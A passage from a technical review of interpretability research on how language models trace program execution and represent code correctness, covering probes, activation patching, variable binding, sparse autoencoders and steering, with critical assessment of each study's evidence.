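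Jin and Rinard generated 500,000 random programs for controlling a robot, each six to ten instructions long, and ran each one on five random grids. Each training example gave the five starting grids with their final grids, followed by the program. They trained a transformer with 350 million parameters to predict the next token in these examples. The examples included the robot's starting and final positions, but none in between. By the end of training, the transformer wrote a correct program for 92.4% of new examples.

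As the model wrote each instruction, Jin and Rinard recorded the model's hidden state, averaged over all layers, and ran the instruction to get the new state of the grid. They trained probes to predict three things about the new state: the direction the robot faced, its position relative to where it started, and whether an obstacle was in front of it. The overall score was the geometric mean of the three accuracies.

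In abstract interpretation, an analyst runs a program on simplified values instead of exact ones. For example, replacing every number with its sign is enough to work out that a negative times a negative is positive. For `sum_odd`, an analyst could track only whether `total` is odd or even, which for [3, 4, 5] gives odd, odd, even. The robot's direction, relative position and obstacles also leave out most of the grid, so following them through a program is an abstract interpretation of that program. The probe's score measures how much of this interpretation can be read from the hidden states.

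The model's programs improved in three stages. For the first half of training, they were repetitive and only about 10% were correct. At one point, the model answered every example with nine instructions to pick up a marker. During the next quarter, the programs became much more varied, but by the end only 25% were correct. In the last quarter, the share of correct programs rose above 90%.

The probes' scores were lowest in the middle stage of training and then rose nearly in step with the share of correct programs (R² = 0.90 for the linear probe over the second half of training). The high early scores were uninformative, because a robot that only picks up markers never moves, and a probe can score well just by learning that the robot stays still.

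The final scores were 63.2% for a linear probe, 79.1% for a probe with one hidden layer and 82.3% for a probe with two. The largest probe also scored 77.3% at predicting the state two instructions ahead. Predicting no change from the exact current state would have scored 75.6%. Jin and Rinard take this as a sign that the hidden states contain information about instructions the model has not yet generated.

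### Swapping what the instructions mean

The probe might have done the tracing itself, like the probe that adds up the digits. The hidden states might contain only the starting grids and the instructions so far, and the probe might have learned to work out the robot's position from those. Jin and Rinard call this the syntactic record hypothesis. Random labels can't test it, because they would break the link between instructions and states, so the probe couldn't predict the labels even from a perfect record.

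Jin and Rinard instead changed the meanings of the instructions. They kept the programs and hidden states, reran the programs under the new meanings, and trained new probes to predict where the robot would now be. If the hidden states recorded only the instructions, a new probe should learn the new meanings as easily as the first probe learned the old ones. If they contained the robot's position and direction under the original meanings, the new probe should do worse.

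In one version, left and right changed places. In the other, all five instructions changed, so that "move" turned the robot left and "pick up a marker" turned it right. The scores for the current state were:

| Probe | Original meanings | Left and right swapped | All five changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2% | 57.3% | 53.1% |
| One hidden layer | 79.1% | 76.7% | 66.7% |
| Two hidden layers | 82.3% | 80.6% | 76.1% |

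Every new probe did worse, and Jin and Rinard reject the syntactic record hypothesis. But the large drops in the last column may have another explanation. With the original meanings, the two marker instructions don't affect the robot's position or direction. With the new meanings, every instruction turns or moves the robot. There is more to keep track of, so a probe might do worse even with a perfect syntactic record.

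Swapping left and right is a fairer test but a weaker one. Apart from obstacles, the robot's new path mirrors the old one, so a probe that could read the real path could work out most of the new one. If the model really represents the robot, the drop should therefore be small. But other factors can also produce a small drop more easily than a large one. For instance, the final grids in the prompt show where the robot really ended up, which helps only the original probe.

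Jin and Rinard also ran a version with the final grids left blank and the programs fixed in advance. In this version, swapping left and right lowered the score by at most 0.7 points for the state one instruction back, which the probes read best. Changing all five instructions lowered it by 5 to 15 points. The original probes' scores still rose with the model's accuracy over the second half of training. This is good evidence that training made the robot's state easier to read from the hidden states, but the evidence that the model held the state itself, and not just a better record of the program, is weaker.

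Memory of the training data does not fully explain these results either. Every training program had at least six instructions, so the model never saw the result of a shorter one, but the probes could still read states from the first five instructions. Their accuracy on the robot's position fell as programs got longer, from 93% after one instruction to 63% after eight for the largest probe. Jin and Rinard see this as errors building up during execution. But guessing would also get less accurate, because after one instruction the robot has moved at most one square.

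In MIT News' *LLMs develop their own understanding of reality as their language abilities improve*, Rinard calls it an open question whether the model uses this information to solve the task. Rinard says the results are consistent with that, but "our experiments are not designed to answer this next question".

### Right probes and wrong answers

Probes also become more accurate as some general models train. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, gave Pythia models a list that paired six names with six tasks, added distracting text, and asked which task went with one name. This resembles tracking which value belongs to which variable. By the end of training, probes on the models with at least a billion parameters were 65% to 71% accurate, while those on the two smaller models stayed near 17%, the accuracy expected from guessing among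 the six tasks.

In one test, the finished model with 1.4 billion parameters got 272 of 400 questions wrong, and a probe picked the right answer for 225 of those. Information about the right answer may have reached the model's final scores without changing its answer, because the model scores every possible answer but outputs only the one with the highest score. Suppose a model always scores A above B, but gives B a higher score than usual when B is right. It will always answer A, but someone who can see B's score can tell when B is right.

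Ravulapalli and Chadha compared a probe on the last hidden state with a probe on the model's output scores, using new wording for the test questions. On questions the model got wrong, the hidden-state probe was 14% accurate and the output-score probe 18%, so the hidden state showed no clear advantage. The experiment used only 20 training examples for each possible answer, and a larger one might find a difference.

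### Dead salmon and random networks

Probes, attribution scores and even some causal methods can produce plausible explanations of neural networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) argues that this is the same problem neuroscientists found when they put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it pictures of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time found regions of the salmon's brain that seemed to respond.

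In one demonstration, probes trained on BERT told positive film reviews from negative ones much better than guessing at every layer, but their performance was not statistically distinguishable at any layer from that of probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. When the task was to predict parts of speech, only probes on BERT's middle layers did better than those on the random copies. Probes can predict parts of speech from random layers because those layers preserve enough of a word's identity, and many words have the same part of speech nearly everywhere.

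Some results pass the test. Méloux and colleagues also predicted the coordinates of places from their names in a Pythia model with 160 million parameters. The vectors entering the first layer already explained about 45% of the variation. Trained layers improved on this slightly, while random layers lowered it to 38% by the end of the network, so the trained model was clearly better in the final layers.

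Their remedy is to compare each result with what the same method finds in B randomised networks:

p = (1 + number of randomised networks that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

If 3 of 100 random networks matched the trained model's score, p would be 4/101, or about 0.04. With 20 random networks, p can be as low as 0.048, just below the usual threshold of 0.05. Researchers can also use partly trained versions of the model or shuffle the labels, depending on which explanation they want to rule out. Méloux and colleagues also want papers to report the uncertainty of their findings and to state whether a claim is about what a network contains or what causes its output.

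They trace many false findings to the fact that several incompatible explanations can fit the same measurements. Comparing a trained model with random networks does not solve this. A trained model that kept a very clear record of the list [3, 4, 5] might beat every random network in a test for the running total without adding the numbers.

Troshin and Chirkova's probes for syntax would probably still beat random networks, but by less than they beat the study's own baseline. For a token's place in the syntax tree, that baseline used only the token itself, while even random layers mix in information from its neighbours. The closest match in Méloux and colleagues' tests is part of speech, for which the middle layers passed the comparison with random networks. Troshin and Chirkova also found the most information about syntax in the middle layers. Their weak results on correctness don't depend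 on this comparison, since it could hardly make them weaker.

Comparison with a random network matters more for the clusters that Sharma and colleagues found, because `public` and `private` might end up together in a random network too. North and colleagues' probes also need that comparison, along with a baseline given only the word for the type. A random network is unlikely to have a head that picks out the type in every example, so the finding that languages share heads is safer than the claim about what those heads represent.

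Jin and Rinard's main result holds up best. They used earlier versions of their own model as partly trained networks, and the probes' scores rose over the last quarter of training even though the programs were no longer becoming more varied. However, the result covers only a small model and a language with five instructions and no conditional branching.

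## Interventions that locate how a model computes a program's result

A probe may find a running total in a model's hidden states even if the model never uses it, so researchers also use interventions to check which states affect the answer. Most of the studies below used open models with 14 billion parameters or fewer, and the largest model had 72 billion. None tested a current frontier model.

### Copying a hidden state between runs

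The most common intervention is activation patching. A researcher runs the model on one program, the donor, and records the model's hidden states. The researcher then runs the model on a second program, the base, but replaces one hidden state with the donor's and lets the remaining layers run as usual. If the answer moves towards the donor's, the copied state contained information that affects the answer.

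A recovery score measures how far the answer moves. The model's scores for the possible next tokens, before softmax turns them into probabilities, are called logits. If d is the logit of the donor's answer minus the logit of the base's answer, then

recovery = (d_patched − d_base) / (d_donor − d_base)

Recovery is 0 if copying the state made no difference, and 1 if the model now prefers the donor's answer as strongly as it did in the donor run.

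Activation patching can show more than a probe can, because a probe may do some of the calculation itself. With patching, only the model's own later layers can turn the copied state into an answer.

Researchers still have to work out what the state contained, which depends on choosing the two programs well. Suppose the base is `sum_odd([3, 4, 7])`, which returns 10, and the donor is `sum_odd([5, 3, 1])`, which returns 9. Different contents would lead to different answers:

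| What the copied state supplies | Answer after patching |
|---|---|
| Nothing that the model uses | 10 |
| The donor's final answer | 9 |
| The donor's first number, 5 | 12 |
| The donor's total after two passes, 8 | 15 |

An answer of 15 would be strong evidence that the model keeps a running total. Neither original run contains 15, so the model would have had to add the 7 from the base run to the 8 from the donor run.

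Where the researcher copies the state also matters. In the first layers, a token's state contains little besides the token, so copying it is much like editing the program. At the end of the network, the last token's state is almost the answer. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues, 2026) tested four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on 45 sets of short Python functions and found the expected high recovery at both ends. In each set, a small edit made the code conflict with its name or comment, for example by changing "even" to "odd".

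The result around layers 10 and 11 was more informative, because a few unedited tokens there carried part of the difference. In one function, after "even" was changed to "odd", one of these tokens was the `0` in the test for even numbers, so the misleading word had apparently affected how the model represented the test itself. The median recovery at these tokens was 0.52, but Abdelsalam and colleagues counted only tokens with a recovery of at least 0.3.

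### Following a chain of variables

Variable binding means linking a name to a value so that later code can use it. Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, trained a 12-layer transformer with 37.8 million parameters to do this. Its training data was 450,000 programs of 17 lines each. Every line but the last sets a variable to a digit or to another variable, and the last line asks for one variable's value. Here is a shortened example:

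```
x = 2
y = x
a = 5
b = a
c = b
#c:
```

The right answer is 5, and finding it takes three steps: from `c` to `b`, from `b` to `a`, and from `a` to 5. The first two lines are a distraction. The training programs needed one to four steps.

The model learned in three phases. For the first 800 training steps, it learned only that the answer is a digit, and got about 12% of programs right. It then learned the shallow rule of answering with the number on the first line, or sometimes the second. In the example, this gives 2. The rule raised accuracy to 56%, because the program generator tended to start long chains near the top. After about 14,000 steps, accuracy began to climb again and ended above 99.9%. Five more training runs with different random starts went through the same phases.

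To find the mechanism behind the last phase, Wu and colleagues changed the number at the start of a chain, for example from `a = 5` to `a = 7`, and copied hidden states from the changed run into the original. The positions where copying changed the answer moved along the chain in later layers. In this example, they would be the `5`, then the `a` in `b = a`, the `b` in `c = b`, the `c` in the question, and finally the colon. Attention heads in layers 6 and 7 carried the number over the first step, heads in layers 7 to 9 over the next two, and heads in layer 11 to the colon. One head in layer 8 worked on both the second and third steps, which suggests a general way of looking up a variable.

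The model also encoded names and numbers separately. Swapping only the part of a hidden state that encoded the digit produced the expected answer 92% of the time, and swapping only the part that encoded the name did so 87% of the time. Wu and colleagues compare this to computer memory, in which a name serves as the address of a value.

The finished model still used the shallow rule. If `a = 5` were the first line, the model would usually pass the 5 to the colon in an early layer, without following the chain. This shortcut worked only for programs about as long as those used in training. When the answer was on the first line, accuracy fell sharply for programs shorter than 14 lines or longer than 17. The model could follow chains of up to 13 steps when the answer was further down.

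The mechanism that patching revealed does not explain those long chains, because moving a number one line per layer for 13 steps would take more than 12 layers. The patching signal was already weaker on chains of three and four steps, so the model may sometimes move a number across several lines at once.

Wu and colleagues also trained probes to read the values of all 26 possible variables at the end of each line. The best probe got the whole program state right only 8.9% of the time. They suggest that the model tracks only the variables it needs. But a transformer of this kind reads from left to right, so its hidden state at `b = a` is fixed before the question appears and cannot depend on whether the question asks about `b`. More likely, the model stores each value on the line where it was assigned, and the probes failed because the values are not all in one place.

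Larger models trained on ordinary text seem to use more than one lookup method. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) studied nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, using lists such as "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam" followed by a question about one of the pairs. A model might find the answer by the pair's position in the list, by the name in the question, or by a direct pointer to the answer. Gur-Arieh and colleagues chose donor lists so that each method would give a different answer after patching.

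The models used all three methods. In lists of 20 pairs, position controlled the answer near the start and end of the list, but it explained only about 20% of the behaviour in the middle. When none of the methods predicted the answer, the model usually chose an item from a nearby pair. The lists were written as sentences rather than programs, but a function with 20 variables poses a similar problem. If models use the same methods on such a function, they could sometimes take a value from a neighbouring assignment.

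### When an answer becomes usable

In *From Brewing into Resolution*, Chen and colleagues used their linear probes to measure "availability", which is whether the right answer can be read from a hidden state. They also measured "readiness", which is whether the model's remaining layers can use that answer. They tested 16 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on 24,300 programs in six groups: values passed along unchanged, arithmetic, conditionals, function calls, loops and unrolled loops.

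Every prompt ended with a comment such as `# The value of result is "`, so the next token should be the answer. To test whether the answer was ready at a given layer, Chen and colleagues copied that layer's hidden state at the end of the prompt into a second run that contained only the comment. They checked whether the remaining layers favoured the right digit. The comment alone strongly biases the model towards the digit 1, so they first subtracted the logits it produces without the copied state. They counted an answer as ready only if the probe was also right at that layer.

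In Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, which has 28 layers, answers became ready an average of 10.7 layers after they became available. Across the 16 models, the gap ranged from 24% to 42% of the network's depth.

The definitions make some gap likely, because an answer can never be ready before the probe has found it. A lucky early guess by the probe would also widen the gap, but the average stayed at about ten layers when Chen and colleagues required the probe to be correct at two or three layers in a row. A harder problem is that the second run doesn't include the program. If the model is still collecting information from the code at layer 12, a state copied from that layer will fail the test because the second run can't supply the rest. The 10.7-layer gap therefore probably includes some ordinary calculation, as well as any layers the model needs to turn a finished answer into a usable form.

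A model's internal states produce the right answer more often once that answer becomes ready. Chen and colleagues copied states into a neutral prompt and let the model choose from its whole vocabulary. States from earlier layers produced the right answer 3% to 18% of the time, depending on the type of program and the layer, compared with 20% to 44% for states from the layer where the answer became ready.

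A model can fail because the answer never becomes ready, or because later layers lose an answer that was ready. More arithmetic mostly increased the second kind of failure. When the number of arithmetic steps rose from two to four, the share of programs in which Qwen2.5-Coder-7B reached a ready answer and then lost it rose from 25.4% to 47.5%.

Nested function calls had a more dramatic effect. In one program, `process` calls `dispatch`, which calls `route`, and each function makes a small change to the number before returning it. Chen and colleagues call a program resolved if the answer became ready at some layer and the final output was also right. The last row of this table follows from the other two:

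| Function calls in Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | One level | Three levels |
|---|---|---|
| Answer became ready | about 79% | about 40% |
| Answer became ready and the output was right | 61.1% | 2.5% |
| Share of ready answers that survived | about 77% | about 6% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle is getting the answer ready, but their figures suggest otherwise. The share of answers that became ready fell by half, while the share of ready answers that survived fell by more than nine-tenths. Later layers may have overwritten nearly all the right answers. Many of the answers may also never have been properly ready, because an answer counted as ready if the right digit ranked first at just one layer.

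Another test took the state from the layer where an answer had become ready and blended it back in two layers later. This corrected 47.8% of the outputs in which the model had lost a ready answer, which is evidence that those states still contained something useful. However, the test used the known right answer to choose which state to restore. The same treatment also made between 4% and 40% of the right outputs wrong, depending on the type of program.

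### Looped and unrolled twins

Orvalho and Kwiatkowska found that unrolling a loop could lower a model's accuracy. To investigate why, Chen and colleagues wrote pairs of programs that make the same updates, one using a loop and the other writing out each update in turn. In one pair, `a` starts at 3 and `b` at 4, and the line `a, b = b, a + 1` runs four times. The values of `(a, b)` become (4, 4), (4, 5), (5, 5) and (5, 6), so the program returns 5.

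Qwen2.5-Coder-7B resolved 35.5% of the looped programs and 28.0% of the unrolled ones. The answer became readable at a similar depth in both, but it more often failed to become ready in the unrolled programs.

For a closer look, Chen and colleagues took 107 pairs that update two variables, like the one above. The twins behaved alike up to layer 21, after which the looped version increasingly favoured the right digit. Most of this advantage came from the feed-forward part of the layers, which, unlike attention, processes each token's vector separately. They copied its output from the looped run into the unrolled run, using 70 pairs in which the model had got the unrolled version wrong:

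| What they copied | Logit gap closed | Answers corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Looped twin's feed-forward outputs, layers 25 and 26 | 82.6% | 13 of 70 |
| Looped twin's feed-forward output, layer 26 | 59.8% | 1 of 70 |
| Looped twin's attention output, layer 26 | 10.9% | 0 of 70 |
| Unrelated program's feed-forward output, layer 26 | 29.5% | 0 of 70 |

The gap in the table is the difference between the twins' logits for the right digit. Closing most of it raises the right digit's score, but a wrong digit may still score higher, so closing 82.6% of the gap can correct only 13 answers. In some pairs, the model may also have got the looped version wrong, which would leave nothing correct to copy.

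The controls used one layer, so the fair comparison is with the second row. In that comparison, the looped twin closed about twice as much of the gap as an unrelated program did, but it corrected only one answer. The late feed-forward outputs clearly contribute to the looped version's advantage, but it is less clear how often they decide the answer. The test also does not show why these outputs differ. They come from some of the network's last layers, so the cause could lie much earlier.

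Chen and colleagues limit this explanation to one model and to loops that update two variables. In a related test, they looked for the component that made a wrong digit overtake the right one. It was mostly attention in the general Qwen2.5 models and mostly the feed-forward part in the Llama and DeepSeek-Coder models.

Every answer in the study was a single digit, and the models gave their answers without writing out steps. A pilot with 200 programs and two-digit answers also found a gap between availability and readiness, but it was too small to show much more. On a sample from CRUXEval, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B got 50.5% of the outputs right, far below the best models of late 2025. The model's collapse on three nested calls is therefore weak evidence about frontier models, and what happens in its late layers cannot explain GPT-5.2's much larger drop on unrolled loops.

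### Operations that work outside their own task

If a model has something like an interpreter's instructions, one part of its computation should work on data from another task. Chen, Zhang and Feng (2026) tested this in *Latent Assembly* with tables of people's jobs and cities. In the donor run, the model had to select Alice's record and give her job, which was doctor. In the base run, it had to give Bob's city from a different table.

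They copied the donor's hidden state from a point after the model had selected a record but before it had retrieved the job. The model then output "Lima", Alice's city in the base table, so the copied state evidently specified only which record to use. If the state had contained the donor's answer, the output would have been "doctor". If it had contained both the choice of Alice and the request for a job, the output would have been "lawyer", Alice's job in the base table. The result was the same every time in Qwen2.5-14B and Gemma-4-12B, and in 83% of cases in Llama-3.1-8B.

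Chen, Zhang and Feng then located the operations that retrieve a value, add two numbers and compare two quantities. They found each operation on a separate task and fitted mathematical maps that convert the output of one into a form the next can take as input. With these maps fixed, they linked the three operations to solve a new problem, in which the model retrieves a sensor's reading, adds a correction and compares the result with a threshold.

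The linked operations gave the right answer 81% of the time in Qwen. When the researchers gave the final comparison its correct input state, the score was 90%, so most of the errors came from the comparison itself. Qwen scored 100% when it could write out its reasoning, but only 33% when asked to answer directly, which is about what guessing among "above", "below" and "equal" would give. Redirecting the first operation to another sensor changed the final answer correctly in 99% of cases, which is good evidence that the later operations used the retrieved value.

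The chain worked only because the researchers' software passed each value to the next operation and started that operation. The model alone scored 33%, which suggests that it could not reliably link the three operations in a single pass. On two simpler tasks, though, the model alone scored higher (93% and 96%) than the linked operations (71% and 80%). Errors also built up along the chain. On comparisons without ties, accuracy fell from 99% with two operations to 85% with ten.

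There is also evidence that the models normally use these operations. Chen, Zhang and Feng took prompts with different answers and swapped only the small part of the hidden state that an operation reads. The answer switched in 89% to 99% of cases in Qwen and Gemma, but in at most 0.6% when they swapped everything except that part. None of these tasks involved source code, although retrieving a field from a record is much like looking up a variable.

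### Arithmetic in symbols, words and code

Nikankin and colleagues proposed in 2025 that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics". In their account, many neurons (the individual units of the feed-forward part) each respond to a simple pattern in the numbers. For 47 + 18, one neuron might raise the scores of all answers from 60 to 70, and another the scores of all answers that end in 5. Only 65 gets both increases, so the model doesn't have to carry a digit to find the answer.

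In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) asked whether a model uses the same neurons for a calculation written as symbols, a word problem or Python code. They tested three Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on single operations, such as one addition. They found the neurons that most influenced the answer in each format, then kept those common to all three.

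In Llama-3-8B, these shared neurons were almost enough for addition and subtraction. When Naganna and colleagues replaced the values of all other neurons in the later layers with averages, the score for the right answer stayed close to normal. When they replaced the shared neurons' values instead, the score fell quickly. They did not alter attention or the first 16 layers, so the result covers only the last stage of the calculation.

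For problems that the model had solved in code but failed in symbols, they also copied the shared neurons' values from the code run into the symbolic run. This corrected more than 97% of the failed additions and subtractions, and 80% to 85% of the failed multiplications. Copying values from word problems worked about as well, while copying the same number of random neurons corrected almost nothing. Naganna and colleagues conclude that the formats share one circuit, and that failures come from how it is activated.

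The result is less decisive than it looks because the donor run contained the right answer to the same problem. The copied neurons came from layer 16 onwards, and a probe could already read the answer at layer 19 more than half the time, so much of what moved between the runs may have been the answer itself. The formats clearly share a late stage that produces the answer, but they could still reach it by different methods.

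Comparing what the neurons respond to gives mixed support for a shared method. On average, 31% of the shared neurons fell into exactly the same categories of heuristic in all three formats; for addition, the figure was 54%. Partial agreement was much higher and well above chance.

### Interpreter, heuristics or human tracing

Of these models, Wu's comes closest to a Python interpreter, because its lookup method also worked on chains much longer than those it was trained on. But it processes all the lines together, layer by layer, and still uses its shortcut when the answer is on the first line. A model can therefore combine a general procedure with heuristics, so evidence for one does not rule out the other. The arithmetic neurons fit the heuristic account best.

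To run a branch, an interpreter first tests a condition and then uses the result to choose what to run. In *Test, then Route*, Thavarasa and Sukumar (2026) gave three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters the rule "if the number is greater than 5, output dog, otherwise output cat", with eight examples. They swapped the two words in some donor prompts to tell whether a copied state contained the result of the test or the word to output.

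In Gemma-3-4B, states from layers 21 and 22 contained the result of the test, true or false. Thavarasa and Sukumar copied the state for "false" from a donor prompt with the reversed rule, where the answer was "dog". The model applied its own rule to the copied result and answered "cat". From layer 23 on, the copied state contained the donor's answer instead. The model therefore evaluated the test and chose the word in separate steps, as an interpreter does.

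They did not find a general step for choosing the branch. In each model, changing one small part of the hidden state switched "dog" and "cat" almost perfectly but had almost no effect on another pair of words. Such a step could still exist in a form their methods missed. Their rules were also in ordinary language, not code.

In *The Role of Working Memory in Program Tracing*, Crichton, Agrawala and Hanrahan (2021) found that about half of their participants traced simple programs line by line from the top, while the other half started at the bottom and looked up each value when they needed it. Wu's model is more like the first group, since it prepares values before it reaches the question.

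People and transformers have different limits on memory. In one experiment, Crichton and colleagues showed 15 people ten variables with their values, for two seconds each, and the participants recalled about seven. A transformer can access the hidden states of all earlier tokens, so it does not forget in this way, but it has to find the right value among them within a fixed number of layers.

People and models may still make similar errors. People sometimes swapped the values of two variables when they had too much to remember, and the models that Gur-Arieh and colleagues studied sometimes answered with an item from a nearby pair. The tasks differed too much to show whether people and models confuse the same variables. But Crichton and colleagues did not allow pen and paper, and the models in nearly all of these experiments similarly had to answer without writing out their steps.

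## Internal signals of whether code is correct

Researchers have searched models' hidden states for signs of whether a whole program is correct, as well as for the values it computes. If a model held such information without showing it in its output, developers could use it to decide which programs to test first. The evidence so far comes from open models, mostly with 2 to 30 billion parameters, and none of the studies below tested a current frontier model.

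### Picking the right program out of four

Suppose a researcher has the correct `sum_odd` and a faulty copy with `== 0` in place of `== 1`. The model reads each version along with the task, and the researcher subtracts the faulty version's hidden state from the correct version's. The researcher repeats this for many tasks and summarizes the differences as a single direction v. A new program with hidden state h gets the score v · h, and a higher score should mean the program is more likely to be correct.

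Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues (2025), in *On LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, tried this on four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. One task was to add up the odd numbers at even positions in a list, and a wrong solution used the odd positions instead. Code Llama gave the wrong solution a higher probability than the right one, but ranking them by the direction put the right one first.

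The main test used the direction to pick the correct program out of four. The direction picked correctly on 50% to 56% of tasks from BigCodeBench, a benchmark of practical tasks that use software libraries, and on 41% to 61% of HumanEval's exercises. Guessing would succeed on about 28% and 31%, respectively. Asking the models how confident they were never succeeded on more than 41%.

However, a direction could do well just by separating programs by style, because the right program was always the benchmark's own reference solution and the wrong ones always came from language models. This difference clearly affected the probabilities the models assigned, since picking the most probable program on BigCodeBench found the right one only 5% to 6% of the time, far less often than guessing.

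That cue disappeared when Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues had each model rank ten programs it had written. For all four models on BigCodeBench, the direction fitted on that benchmark ranked a correct program first slightly less often than random choice. Directions fitted on other data beat random choice by about two points at best. On HumanEval, the benchmark's own direction helped two models, made no difference to one and hurt the fourth.

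Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, removed differences in style by pairing each reference solution with a copy containing one small bug, such as `==` changed to `!=` or a deleted statement. On BigCodeBench, a direction fitted on these pairs separated the correct version from the buggy one in 83.3% of new pairs. Using it to choose among the original four candidates gave the right answer only 19.6% of the time, compared with 56.7% for a direction fitted on candidates of that kind. A better choice of layer raised the 19.6% to 32.9%. On HumanEval the gap was much smaller, 47.6% compared with 52.8%.

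Style could explain much of the gap on BigCodeBench, but the score hardly changed when Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues also added faulty programs that another language model had rewritten. Those programs should have restored part of the difference in style. The researchers think that telling a program from a damaged copy of itself is a different task from judging independent solutions. Across 576 combinations of model, data and method, they found no single best way to extract the direction. If these models represent correctness at all, they probably don't use one fixed direction that works everywhere.

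### Predicting success before any code exists

In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, Di Cicco (2026) trained a probe to predict whether Qwen3-4B would solve a programming task, using the model's hidden state at the last token of the prompt, before it had written anything. The model solved 40% of 444 LiveCodeBench tasks at its first attempt. The probe had an AUC of 0.881, compared with 0.5 for guessing, meaning that a randomly chosen task the model went on to solve had an 88.1% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen task it failed.

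Longer prompts tend to describe harder tasks, and prompt length alone gave an AUC of 0.657. Di Cicco therefore predicted each of the 2,560 numbers in the hidden state from prompt length, subtracted the prediction and trained the probe on what was left. The probe's AUC fell only to 0.842, so length explains little of the result.

Task difficulty is a more serious rival explanation, and Di Cicco did not control for it, although the tasks ranged from easy to hard. For example, a model might write ten programs for each of two problems and get nine right on the first and one right on the second. A predictor that gives every program for the first problem the same high score, and every program for the second the same low score, has an AUC of 0.90, even though it can't distinguish right programs from wrong ones within either problem.

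Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, found almost exactly this in Qwen3-Coder-30B. A probe that read the model's hidden state after the problem alone had an AUC of 0.891, about the same as the 0.886 of a probe that read it after the finished program as well. Among programs for the same problem, the first probe scored 0.51, close to guessing, because every attempt starts from the same prompt. The second scored only 0.55. So Di Cicco's probe probably recognised the problems that Qwen3-4B could solve, which is useful to know but doesn't show how a particular program behaves.

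Di Cicco also wanted to know whether a successful repair changes the hidden state in a recognisable way. The model failed 266 tasks at first and repaired only 20 of them in up to four further attempts, which was too few to answer the question.

### Splitting a hidden state into features

One number in a hidden state usually helps to represent many unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to separate them by rewriting the hidden state x as a sum of a few directions chosen from a large collection:

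x̂ = b + Σ aᵢdᵢ

Each direction dᵢ is a feature, aᵢ is how active it is, and b is a constant. The autoencoder calculates each aᵢ as a weighted sum of the numbers in x and sets it to zero if it is below a threshold. Training makes this quantity small:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of active features)

The first term keeps the reconstruction close to the original, and the second keeps most features inactive. For `sum_odd`, one feature might be active for loops and another for odd numbers. Training does not label the features, so researchers have to work out their meanings afterwards.

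In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders*, Tahimic and Cheng (2025) used ready-made autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B, with eight times as many features as the hidden state has numbers. They had the model write solutions to the short exercises in MBPP, then looked for features whose activity at the end of the prompt differed most between the exercises it solved and those it failed.

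The best feature for predicting wrong programs had an F1 score of 0.821, and the best one for predicting right programs had 0.504. This gap mostly reflects how often the model failed, although Tahimic and Cheng concluded that the model detects errors as anomalies but has no matching representation of correct code. The published percentages are consistent with a test set of 272 wrong programs and 116 right ones, in which case the error feature flagged 268 of the wrong programs and also 113 of the right ones. Flagging every program as wrong would have scored slightly higher, at 0.824. Both features had an AUC of only about 0.6, so neither is a reliable predictor.

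### Steering towards correct code

Steering means adding a direction to the hidden state as the model runs:

new state = x + αd

where α sets the strength. Tahimic and Cheng steered along a feature that was active more often for exercises the model solved. This fixed 4.04% of the wrong programs and broke 14.66% of the right ones. With the counts above, that is 11 programs fixed and 17 broken. One of the repaired functions was supposed to count the letters in a string but had returned zero for each of them.

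Removing this feature's direction from the model's weights broke 83.6% of the correct programs, compared with 19.0% for an unrelated feature. The altered model often wrote only comments or nothing at all. The feature also raised the probability of spaces, tabs and comment marks, so it may be necessary for writing any code, correct or not.

Tahimic and Cheng also measured where attention went at the end of a prompt containing a problem description and three test cases. Steering towards correct code raised the test cases' share of attention by 14.6 percentage points, while steering along a feature for incorrect code lowered it by 12.7. The description's share fell both times. Tahimic and Cheng conclude that test cases matter more than descriptions, and they advise developers to put test cases first in their prompts.

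This is a reasonable guess, since the test cases show the function's name and the form of its inputs, but the evidence is weak. Attention weights do not show which parts of the prompt a model uses. The steering towards incorrect code was also about ten times as strong as the steering towards correct code and made the model repeat the digit 8, so the drop in attention was measured in a model that had broken down. Removing the tests or the description from the prompt would be a more direct check.

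Other steering experiments give conflicting results on whether a correctness direction can repair code. According to *Interpreting Code Correctness in Language Models through Activation Steering*, adding one raised first-attempt success on the benchmark MBPP+ by up to 15.6% for Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B and 11.0% for the 7B version. Subtracting it lowered success by up to 12.9% and 11.7%. Miglani, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *A Heckler in the Hidden State*, found no such gain in DiffuCoder-7B. This is a diffusion model, which fills in and revises a partly blank program over several rounds instead of writing it from left to right. Steering towards correct code lowered its success rate from 43.3% to 38.8%, and steering the other way lowered it to 29.8%. Random directions of the same size left the rate at 42.9%.

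DiffuCoder's hidden states contained information about correctness as well as style. A probe could tell correct programs from versions with a small change in meaning, such as `<=` for `<`, with an AUC of 0.67 to 0.69. But Miglani and colleagues suggest that a general verdict may be too coarse to guide repairs, because one wrong program needs a different boundary condition and another lacks an update. A programmer's doubts can be more specific. For example, a programmer who finds code that no hypothesis explains, one of the failures that von Mayrhauser and Vans list, at least knows where to look.

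### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph is a map of how features influence one another, and finally the output, during a single run. To draw one, researchers replace the feed-forward part of each layer with a transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that reproduces that part's output from a few active features. The nodes of the graph are the input tokens, the active features, the possible outputs, and error terms for whatever the transcoder fails to reproduce. The link from node i to node j has the weight

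wᵢⱼ = aᵢ × (effect of one unit of i on the input to j)

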